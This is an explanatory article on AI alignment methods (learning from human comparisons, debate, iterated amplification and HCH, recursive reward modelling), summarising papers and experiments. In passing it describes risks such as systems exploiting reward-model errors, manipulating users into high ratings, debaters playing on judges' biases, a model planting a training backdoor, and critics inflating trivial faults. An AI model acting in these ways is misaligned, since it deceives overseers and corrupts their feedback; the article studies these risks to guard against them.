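# Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and inverse reward design as alternatives to debate

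## Why asking people directly is not enough, and what debate proposes

Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling, inverse reinforcement learning and inverse reward design are ways an artificial intelligence (AI) system might learn what people want when people cannot simply tell it. They belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what humans want. They are alternatives to debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. All five methods try to improve on the simpler approach of asking people which outputs they prefer and training the system on their answers.

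### Learning from comparisons

The simpler method builds on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a number for each result and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher numbers. The rule that supplies the numbers is called the reward function. For a video game, a programmer can use the score. A rule for scrambling an egg is hard to write because it has to work from a robot's sensor readings, and a rough attempt often produces behaviour that earns a high number but leaves the owner dissatisfied. If a person can perform the task, they can demonstrate it instead, but nobody can show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move.

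Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people for comparisons instead. A person watches two clips of the system at work, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the pair goes unused. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives a number to each moment of a clip. If R(A) is the total for clip A and R(B) the total for clip B, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

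$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Two clips with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen. A clip that leads by one point should be chosen about 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95 per cent. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under this formula.

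Meanwhile the system trains against the reward model as though it were the true reward function. People judge new clips of its behaviour, and their judgements are used to update the reward model. These updates matter because the reward model is only an estimate, and a system that trains against a fixed estimate can learn to exploit its mistakes. The process took little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical comparison, and between half an hour and five hours on a whole task. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

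Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This accounts for lapses of attention, but not for errors that most raters share, which the reward model learns as if they were preferences.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that human feedback still has a central role in training, though the later stages now often include synthetic data from written specifications or "constitutions" as well. *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists comparisons and rubrics (written marking criteria) as the two dominant forms of supervision for answers that no program can check.

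### Four reasons to distrust a direct answer

A backflip suits this method because a person who could not program one can still see which of two attempts is better. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) places such tasks between easier ones that people can demonstrate and harder ones that people can neither demonstrate nor judge, because the behaviour is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. In a talk in London in 2018, Amanda Askell gave the example of a large set of industrial robots. She would not be able to judge whether they were doing a good job overall, but a person could check whether one small action by one robot would have a given small result.

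Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give four reasons why people's direct answers go wrong. Among them are that people have cognitive and ethical biases, and that quick answers reflect mostly fast, heuristic judgement when one would like slow deliberation to count as well. Wording alone can also change an answer. OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), mentions that ratings of how wrong an action is can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally".

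People may also lack the knowledge to answer a question. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, depends on both medicine and law, and some questions require more specialities than any one person has. Even with all the relevant facts, a person could not work out the best transit system for a city in a reasonable time.

The remaining reason is that some answers depend on a community. In a trust game, one player gives money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to return. In some communities the right thing may be to return at least half, but this may differ in others. An experimenter could learn a community's answer by asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return, but not by asking how much most trustees *do* return. An individual may not be able to work it out just by thinking harder.

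Feedback from current users fits the worry about quick judgement. Sharma and colleagues looked at ratings from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude and found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher approval rate than the baseline. These users may want to defer to the assistant, a possibility that Sharma and colleagues leave open. But if they would later regret deferring, training on their approval teaches the assistant the wrong behaviour.

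Irving and Askell think a right answer still exists in such cases. It is the judgement a person would reach if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helped them avoid those biases. They call this judgement the person's reflective equilibrium, a term from philosophy, and one could define alignment as acting on it.

They hold this definition loosely, because they are unsure whether reflective equilibrium is well defined for humans, whose moral judgements come from a messy mix of processes in which reasoning plays a limited part. They cite Sugden's remark that a human is not a rational being inside an "error-prone psychological shell". If that is right, correcting people's errors need not reveal a settled set of preferences, and correcting the same errors in a different order might give a different result. They also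 expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing after any amount of reflection. When a system recognises such a disagreement, they fall back on caution, and the system can choose something reasonable on either view or wait. They concede that waiting does not help a driver whose brakes have failed, but they believe that a safe form of inaction usually exists for the long-term decisions that concern them most.

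### The debate game

Debate is an attempt to approximate reflective equilibrium using a human judge with ordinary knowledge and limited time. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and each trains only to win. Neither has to defend an assigned position, and both may give the same answer.

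Debate is trained by self-play, the technique that produced superhuman Go programs. The same network can play both sides, so the opponent improves as the player does. Since human time is expensive, a reward model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and decide most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

Another motive Askell gave for drawing out reasons is that they cover many cases at once. A system that has learned that people eat only so much at a meal doesn't need to ask them whether they would prefer an omelette or a thousand hot dogs.

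Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a liar keeps losing to an opponent who exposes the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Irving and Askell state the same hope as a hypothesis about optimal play, that when each side gives the argument most convincing to a human, debate produces true, useful answers. Whether it does depends on the judge and the kind of question, and only experiments can settle it.

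Both papers illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge, who likes warmth, leans towards Bali. Alaska's advocate points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alaska's advocate has no answer and loses. The judge might have thought the matter settled at any stage, and would have picked Bali at first, Alaska after the passport objection, and Bali again after the reply.

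By design, the exchange leaves out beaches, jet lag, the price of flights and nearly everything else that bears on the choice. The full set of arguments and counterarguments forms a tree far too large to show anyone, so a debate follows a single path through it. If Alaska's advocate is skilled, it will have chosen its most promising line of argument, so losing on that line is evidence that it would have lost on the others. For the same reason, a novice can learn something about an opening move in Go from one game between strong players. The inference fails if the advocate overlooked a good reply.

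Irving and colleagues support the claim partly with an analogy from complexity theory. Its original form assumed that the honest debater could simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, but *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment without human participants. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the images, and on 74.4 per cent when the dishonest program did not have to name a digit in advance and could win through any wrong guess by the judge.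 Honesty therefore had an advantage, at least when the judge was a classifier, which cannot be flattered as a person can.

### When the judge is weak

If one side in a debate opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the other side may never change the judge's mind. Psychologists use the term belief bias for people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they agree with it, regardless of its logic.

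Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It can help judges who drop a bias once somebody points it out to reach better answers than they could alone, but judges who enjoy hearing the bias confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training then produces debaters that are very good at it. Irving and Askell guess that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. Askell called the idea speculative in her talk, and she and Irving add in their joint paper that the zone between the two outcomes could be very wide, or that the threshold could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would often fall short. Nobody knew whether ordinary people were above or below the threshold.

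Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In their study, 369 people each judged one AI-written debate about a detective story with a known culprit. When one side used rhetoric that plays on a bias, such as padding or needless jargon, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This figure is an average over debates in which that side was right and debates in which it was wrong.

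The figure does not measure how often trained debaters would come up with such tactics, because the researchers instructed the debaters to use them and kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge. Only one side used the trick in any debate, whereas self-play would presumably teach it to both, and the effects might then partly cancel. Still, training debaters to win favours any tactic that wins votes, and these tricks win votes regardless of the truth. Liu and colleagues do not think debate is hopeless, and they suggest giving judges checklists and explicit criteria, as some have proposed for courts.

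### Two families of alternatives

Irving and Askell focus on debate so that they can cover it in depth, and give the alternatives a single paragraph. They describe debate as a modified version of iterated amplification, and recursive reward modelling as a further variant. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to produce the combined answer in one pass. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems that people have already trained help them evaluate the work of the next one. Like debate, both methods train a system on people's answers or verdicts, and try to improve those before the system learns from them. They therefore depend on whether such help improves people's conclusions, and on which people take part.

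Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour by finding a reward function that would explain it. Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer has written as evidence of what the designer intended, given the settings the designer had in mind. In both methods, human limitations are part of the explanation for what people do or write, so missing a train after running for it does not count as evidence of wanting to stay on the platform.

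The families overlap somewhat. The formula for comparisons is already a way to infer hidden values from fallible choices. It assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, and so choose better options more often than worse ones. The inverse methods apply this kind of inference to ordinary conduct and written objectives, and some versions replace random error with a more realistic account of how people go wrong. The inference is difficult because a strange choice can come from a strange goal or from an ordinary goal pursued badly, and the choice alone may not show which.

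## Iterated amplification, in which people divide hard questions into easier ones

A person who cannot tell which of two plans for a city's transit system is better may still know what to find out, such as the cost of each plan and the groups it would serve badly. Iterated amplification uses this knowledge to train an AI system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks "beyond human scale", which no single person can perform or judge, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

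Evidence about the long-term health of a transit system takes ten years to arrive. A measure such as user satisfaction is available sooner, but Christiano and colleagues warn that an AI system trained to maximise it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### A person with helpers

Ordinarily, a system in training, X, would learn from answers that a human expert, H, gives alone. In iterated amplification, H can put smaller questions to several copies of X and read their replies before answering the original question. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the amplified system, which consists of H and the copies of X. X learns from the amplified system's answers as it would have learned from H's.

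In an earlier post, *Capability amplification*, Christiano (2016) imagines what one round of this might look like. A system replies "I don't know" when asked whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person with 20 seconds asks it how solubility is measured, and it replies that solubility is the amount that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. It also says that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person can then combine these facts, which the system could not do itself, and answer that sugar is about six times more soluble.

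The way H splits questions and combines the replies implicitly defines a good answer, so nobody has to define one in advance. This work usually involves values as well as facts. For example, a comparison of two transit plans depends on what risks a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn to make such judgements while it becomes more capable.

The general scheme leaves open which tasks X trains on, how H and the copies of X work together, and how X learns from them. In the 2018 paper, the task is answering questions, and H delegates by asking a series of subquestions that copies of X answer. X learns by supervised learning, in which it is trained to predict the amplified system's answer to each question.

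### The training loop

Training runs four processes in parallel, on questions drawn from a fixed distribution.

1. H answers some of the questions with X's help. For a question Q, H poses a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer A₁. After a set number of such exchanges, k, H gives a final answer A. The program stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. A second model, H′, trains on the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
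3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The program keeps each question and its final answer, and drops the steps between.
4. X trains on these pairs, and so learns to get from the question to the answer in one pass.

Answering questions with the help of the copies is the amplification step, and training X to reproduce the answers unaided is the distillation step.

The predictor H′ is meant to save human time. It has to learn only how to split questions and combine replies, so Christiano and colleagues expect it to need much less data than a model that had to learn the whole task from H. But H has to keep providing transcripts after the first batch, because X's replies change as X improves, and a predictor trained only on transcripts with poor replies would not learn how H responds to good ones.

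At the start X answers at random, so it can't help H. But H can answer some questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into parts that X can handle. X learns the answers to these as well, and the range of questions it can answer grows. The amplified system stays modestly ahead of X throughout, so X's training target improves as X does. X can still learn when the lead is small, for example if ten copies working together do 10 per cent better than one copy alone.

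OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), assumes that a person can identify the smaller parts of a given piece of the task and can do very small pieces themselves. Someone defending a network of servers and routers, for example, could ask about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Dividing these questions further eventually produces ones a person can answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

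If this works, X approximates the output of an exponentially large team of copies of H. If each question is split into three subquestions, the tenth level down has 59,049 copies of H. X can answer without such a team because each round of training splits a question only once and trains X on just the question and the result.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately discard the decomposition. People can often divide an interesting problem into parts, but solving the parts independently can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole, and the trained system, X, can find shortcuts for solving it whole. A person's way of splitting a question therefore determines which answer X should give, but not how X reaches it. A drawback is that the human-readable transcripts do not show how X reaches its answers.

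The method can also handle material that is too long for H to read. Suppose the question is about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H may be able to split this question without seeing the document, then split the parts again, until each remaining question concerns an isolated fact that H can look up. Unlike H, X processes the whole document, and it can reuse that work for many questions about the same text, which sped up training about tenfold in the experiments.

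### The resemblance to AlphaGo Zero

Programs for board games had already used a similar loop. Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to Expert Iteration, which had done well at Hex, and to AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) explains the parallel with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor.

AlphaGo Zero learns to predict, from a board position, which move it will eventually choose and who will win. Before each move, it runs 1,600 steps of a search through possible continuations, guided by these predictions. The search usually finds a better move than the predicted one, and the program then trains its predictions to match the move the search settled on. Better predictions improve the next search, whose results further improve the predictions. In iterated amplification, the search corresponds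 to the amplification step and training on its results to the distillation step.

AlphaGo Zero's search pursues an external objective, winning under the rules of Go, whereas iterated amplification has no external objective. OpenAI describes the difference by saying that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that even two players who move at random will finish a game of Go, and one of them will win. Bad play therefore still produces information about winning, whereas bad answers to subquestions provide no such check. Someone conceded in reply that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and gave this as part of the motivation for running experiments.

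Christiano wanted to do without an outside score because he did not know where to find one that tracks what people care about. He thought that a powerful search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with its users, but that letting the system think for longer might. If the system starts out close enough to wanting to be aligned, more thought could make it both more capable and better aligned. This argument depends on each round of improvement preserving alignment, and Christiano presented finding a method that does this as an open research problem.

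Distillation has to preserve it too. Another commenter thought this was the hardest part of the approach, because training on good answers does not guarantee that supervised learning is safe. X could match the amplified system on nearly every training question and still do something harmful on a rare one. The possible remedies discussed are adversarial training (looking for inputs on which a system fails), formal verification and tools for inspecting a model. The 2018 experiments measured average accuracy, so they have little bearing on this worry.

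### A worked example

One task in those experiments, computing powers of a permutation, is small enough to follow by hand. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two items sent to the same one. For example, the cycle 1→3→5→2→4→1 is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 5. The task is to find which number is a given number of steps from a given starting point. Mathematicians write σ(x) for the number one step from x and σᵏ(x) for the number k steps from x, where σᵏ is the kth power of the permutation.

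The rule for splitting the question is to take half the steps, take the same number again from wherever that leads, and add a single step if the total is odd:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))\big)$$

To find the fifth power of 1, H first asks X for the second power of 1. The correct answer is 5, because the path runs 1→3→5. H then asks for the second power of 5, which is 4, because the path runs 5→2→4. One more step leads from 4 to 1, so H answers 1. In the experiments, single steps are primitive questions, which means the program looks up the correct answer without consulting X. X then trains on the question "fifth power of 1" with the answer 1, without the intermediate answers 5 and 4.

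Second and third powers need only single steps, so the amplified system can find them even while X's answers are no better than guesses. Once X has learned these, the amplified system can find powers from 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63. Consistent with this, the amplified system's accuracy on second and third powers rose quickly to 100 per cent, and at every level X was less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. The researchers drew equal numbers of questions from each of the five ranges. If X had been trained on only the highest powers, it could not have answered the subquestions about lower ones well.

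### Five tasks without an answer key

In all five tasks, X received a large amount of data and answered questions about it. The tasks grew from size 8 to size 64 during training, for instance from permutations of 8 items to permutations of 64. The size increased each time X correctly predicted at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data. A hand-written program served as H.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
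|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powers | Where do k steps from x lead? | Take half the steps, then half again, and add one if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable that is defined in terms of other variables? | Look up the definition, find the values of the two variables in it, and combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
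| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way from x to the labelled one, and ask for the label of that point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y along one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The shortest-path task shows that H can help without making a question smaller. To find the first point on the way from x to y, the program queries X with that same question and treats the reply as a draft. It gets a second candidate by either querying X again or picking a random neighbour of x. It rejects any candidate that is not a neighbour of x. If both pass, it queries X for their distances to y and keeps the closer one. Early in training, the drafts are useless and the program usually keeps a random neighbour. Over many rounds, it keeps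 the better suggestions and X's drafts improve.

The researchers compared X with a model trained by ordinary supervised learning on the correct answers. X learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. The researchers hoped to match supervised learning but did not expect to beat it, since X never saw the correct answers.

Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, supplied by the hand-written program. An outside expert could not practically provide tens of millions of examples. Amplification reduces the expert's work, but X still trained on millions of answers, which H′ and earlier versions of X produced. Each answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both models, and X trained on it about ten times before it was discarded. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question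 as supervised learning, but the runs took no longer because a second machine generated answers while the first one trained.

These results partly address the worry about stability. X trained on answers that depended on its own earlier answers, with no score to correct it, and still converged on correct answers in all five tasks. As a precaution, though, the copies that answered subquestions used an average of X's settings over about the last 1,000 training batches, which seemed in early trials to make training steadier.

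However, the hand-written program never made a mistake of its own, and the lookups were always correct. The program also had a good method for each task built into it. For computing powers of a permutation, that method was repeated halving, which is most of the solution. The experiments therefore show that if somebody already has a correct method of splitting questions, X can learn a complex skill from it.

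### What the experiments simplified

Christiano and colleagues say much the same in their list of simplifications. They concede that, because a program took the place of the person, the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. Other researchers have since tested this with people and with language models. The experiments also do not show whether a model could learn the messy decompositions that real tasks would require. OpenAI said in its announcement that using a human would have introduced complications, and that the team planned to involve people later.

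Every task also had an answer that a computer could work out. This made the experiments easy to run and check, but the method is meant for tasks whose answers nobody can compute or judge.

The experiments also simplified how X learns, by training it to copy the amplified system's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspect that in many important applications, one would instead learn a reward function from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. This would bring back the risk that X exploits mistakes in the learned reward function.

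The last item on their list is the choice of questions. X has to practise the questions people care about and every kind of subquestion that might come up. For the toy tasks, the researchers could write down a suitable distribution at the start. A designer who began with questions about transit policy would have to work out what subquestions these lead to, and what further subquestions those lead to. The mix of questions also determines how X divides its limited capacity among them.

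### HCH, the limit of the process

Christiano's *Capability amplification* works out what X would become if amplification could go on forever and distillation lost nothing. It starts with a system that never answers, so a person who can consult only that system is working alone. Another round of amplification gives a person who can consult people working alone, and the next gives a person who can consult people with helpers of their own. Given some technical assumptions, the sequence settles on a limit that further amplification does not change. Christiano describes this limit as very similar to HCH, an idea he had introduced earlier. HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is a person who can ask subquestions of copies of themselves, who can do the same.

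*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up cognitive work, illustrates the structure with a multiplication problem. Each person has 15 minutes, and the person at the top must find 351 × 5,019. They ask one copy for 300 × 5,019 and another for 51 × 5,019, then add the replies, 1,505,700 and 255,969, to get 1,761,669. The first copy might have asked another copy for 3 × 5,019. A real system would limit the total number of calls, but HCH has no limit. Questions must become easier at each level, because a person who passes a question on unchanged starts an endless chain in which nobody does any work.

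Nobody could build HCH, because it would need an unlimited number of people. It is useful because it splits the doubts about iterated amplification into two questions: whether HCH would give good answers, and whether a trained X would come close to HCH. It also sets an upper limit on what X can learn through amplification. If no number of copies of a person could accomplish a task together, however they organised themselves, then amplification based on that person cannot teach X to do it.

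Christiano imagines asking many copies of a person who has never learned calculus to write a very good textbook on general relativity, with each copy working for only one day. It may be impossible to teach such a person general relativity in a day. The understanding would have to be spread over a great many copies, none of whom has it, yet together they must write individual sentences that convey the theory correctly. Christiano says only that this "sounds like a hard problem".

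He also constructs a case in which dividing the question cannot work. A person's brain stores a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of binary digits, and the only way to consult the rule is to read the person a string at one digit per second. A copy of the person that lasts an hour can hear 3,600 digits. Because the rule is random, its values for short strings give no information about longer ones, so no number of hour-long copies could work out the value for a string of 4,000 digits. The same person could do it alone with another seven minutes. How much this matters depends on whether people store anything important in this way.

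People's values might be an example, because understanding what someone values may require giving them a long time to reflect, and a day with them might not be enough however clever the system is. This affects whether HCH could reach what Irving and Askell call reflective equilibrium, which allows a person unlimited time. Christiano accepts that the limit may be real but doubts that it is important. A capable system with only a basic grasp of human values could remain under human control and learn more later. Until then, it would lack a nuanced understanding of what people consider terrible, so it would have to be especially cautious or risk doing such things.

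Ought's taxonomy describes ways to make the structure more powerful. In the basic version, a person must be able to read everything they pass on, so they cannot sort a list of a million items. Ought's remedy is pointers, labels that each stand for a piece of data. A person can hand a label to a copy without looking at the data, or open it and see a part. With pointers and subquestions, a tree of people can in principle carry out any computation, because each person could perform one step of a very simple computer. Another extension, strong HCH, lets a person send follow-up messages to the same copy. These additions remove limits on what people can pass to one another, but somebody still has to find a procedure for them to follow, and nobody has found one for the textbook.

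The final answer also depends heavily on the people in the tree. Ought points out that it will be wrong if the person at the top makes a mistake, and that a mistake lower down can also spoil it if the people who use that result are careless. Whether such errors grow over repeated rounds is an empirical question.

### Could it work for a transit system?

Christiano and colleagues left a convincing demonstration on a real task to later work, but gave reasons to think such a demonstration was likely. Their main example is comparing two designs for a public transit system. At the top level, a person might ask which design is more useful and which costs less, and have copies of X search both for possible problems.

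Each of these questions divides further. One can compare usefulness by identifying particular routes and groups of users and asking how well each design meets their needs for frequent, cheap or predictable service. One can also forecast how many people will travel, starting from current use. For construction costs, one copy of X could find comparable projects and estimate what they cost, while another works out how the new project differs from them. The city also has to weigh costs today against later costs, which raises questions about the interest rate on its debt and how much its people care about the future in itself.

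The person then has to weigh all of this, perhaps with further help from X. The list of questions need not be complete or efficient, as long as a copy of X that has read the replies does better than one that has not.

The broader argument is an analogy with organisations, which often do much better than individuals. Christiano and colleagues think that copies of X would be easier to coordinate than people in an organisation. The copies can work one after another on tasks that are hard to do in parallel. They are also trained only to solve the problem they are given, which removes the office politics and conflicting preferences that managers face. This last advantage assumes that the training worked as intended.

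One weakness of the analogy is that real workers have much longer to learn. A transport planner has years of experience, and longtime colleagues share knowledge that none of them wrote down, whereas a copy of the person in HCH has only a day or 15 minutes. X can accumulate knowledge over training, but only through answers that some amplified system could already produce.

The parts of a plan also affect one another. More frequent trains attract more passengers, whose fares pay for more trains. OpenAI's security example has a separate subquestion for such interactions. If most of the difficulty lies in that subquestion, splitting off the others does little to make the original question easier.

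Decomposition would be unnecessary if cities had good long-run data on thousands of transit systems, because an AI system could search for the method that best predicted success. Christiano and colleagues propose it for cases where no such measure of success exists. The person's questions then determine which design counts as better, and if the person leaves out something that matters, there is no score to reveal the omission.

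## Recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help people evaluate

Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications of amplification would train a system on a learned reward function instead of having it copy answers, as recursive reward modelling does. A person judges an AI system's work with help from previously trained systems, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the new system is trained to earn a high reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, mostly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented the method as a research direction in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) and warned that its success is not guaranteed.

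The proposal is about agents, meaning systems that take a series of actions, such as writing software or running a business. It aims to make one agent do what one user intends. It leaves aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to combine different people's preferences.

### Two assumptions

Researchers used reward modelling, without the recursion, to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. The user judges only the results and doesn't have to work out which actions produced them, so the agent can find methods that the user would never have thought of. Leike and colleagues hope for solutions like the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

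Leike and colleagues assume that a reward model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and machine learning models given enough labelled examples have learned concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that learned models do badly on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs designed to fool them, but they do not think these problems contradict the assumption.

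They also assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" can mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They note an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. A bare "yes" gives the user nothing to examine, so the user has to answer the question again to check it. They suggest asking for an explanation as well, because checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

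After moving to OpenAI, Leike defended the second assumption at greater length in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He points out that football spectators can tell who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones they could not build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take perhaps 12 hours in total. When the conference had separate committees judge the same papers, they still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the conference rejects most submissions, so two committees would often agree by chance, and they could also agree on a wrong decision.

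The essay also gives counterexamples. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot tell without laboratory equipment whether a pill contains what the label claims, and low-quality products often flood such markets. Work designed to deceive may be especially hard to judge. A malicious system could plant a back door in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

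The repair for yes-or-no questions fails if a system cannot explain what it knows. Leike discusses a hypothetical AI system that predicts biological processes well enough to design a drug but cannot explain why the drug works. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and trials could miss side effects that appear slowly. For code with the same problem, he would throw out anything the system cannot support with evidence, which protects the user from hidden bugs but also discards good code that lacks such evidence. Leike accepts that recursive reward modelling will not scale indefinitely. By 2022 he wanted it to scale only far enough for people to supervise AI systems that do alignment research.

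### How the recursion works

The user first trains an agent, A₁, with unaided feedback. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of A₂, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps the user judge the work of Aₖ. An assistant might summarise a large amount of material, supply background information, solve a smaller problem for the user, or interpret what is going on inside Aₖ. The assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps evaluate.

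In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike described an agent that designs a computer chip so complicated that even an expert could not understand the whole design. The user can still list what matters about a chip, such as its speed and how it handles heat, and train a separate assistant to report on each. If the user can't judge the report on heat, they divide that evaluation in the same way, and continue until they reach reports they can judge unaided. Training starts with the assistants that write those reports and works upwards.

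Consulting all these people and assistants about everything the chip designer does would be too slow, so a reward model learns to predict the verdict they would reach together and supplies the reward during training. In practice, Leike and colleagues think it might make more sense to train all the agents at the same time, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will have to evaluate. The agents could be copies of a single model.

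As the number of levels grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on assistants. In 2018, it was an open question whether an assistant's mistakes cause larger mistakes at the next level. The method also assumes that judging is easier than doing at every level. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge AI answers, critiques, and critiques of critiques. Accuracy generally rose from answers to critiques but slipped for critiques of critiques.

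Some tasks may never break down into evaluations that a person can make reliably. Leike gave moral philosophy as a possible example. He said a user could judge whether a book on the subject was new, interesting and intuitively plausible, but he did not know how to tell whether it had changed the reader's values in the right direction.

Leike also said that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage" in 2019. A good test needs a task that is too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for existing systems to learn. Researchers could create such a task artificially by asking an amateur to recognise checkmate with help from an assistant that colours the threatened squares. But he thought simpler experiments could show how well training copes with occasional wrong labels. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* later included recursive reward modelling among the techniques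 the company wanted to use, because models might otherwise learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

### A plan and its largest weakness

Suppose a city needs a plan for its night buses. One agent, A₂, is trained to propose a plan, and another, A₁, is trained to name the plan's largest weakness, perhaps that no bus stops at the hospital when the late shift ends. The user checks whether the criticism is true and how much it matters, then scores the plan.

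A₂ is rewarded with the plan's score, and A₁ is rewarded for how useful its criticism was to the user. In an online discussion of the paper, Leike simplified this into a game that A₂ wins if the plan passes and A₁ wins if it fails. A₁ gains nothing by inventing a weakness if the user can see that it isn't real, because the plan then passes.

Let x be the plan, y the weakness, and φ(x, y) the statement that the plan passes once the user has considered that weakness. A₂ can be sure of winning if

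$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

which means that there is a plan x such that, for all weaknesses y, the plan passes. Suppose A₂ has three plans to choose from and A₁ can raise either of two objections.

| Plan | If A₁ raises hospital access | If A₁ raises cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few cheap routes | Fails | Passes |
| Buses on every route | Passes | Fails |
| Main routes and the hospital | Passes | Passes |

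The formula is true here because the last plan passes whichever objection A₁ raises. Without that plan, the formula would be false, and A₁ could always win by choosing the right objection. The search for a plan corresponds to "there is", and the search for a weakness corresponds to "for all".

The user hears only one objection, which, as in debate, is enough only if it is the strongest. If A₂ proposes a few cheap routes and A₁ complains about the cost, a bad plan passes and A₂ learns to propose more like it. The user must also judge the objection correctly. A₁ gains from any objection the user accepts, so it could learn to make trivial faults sound serious.

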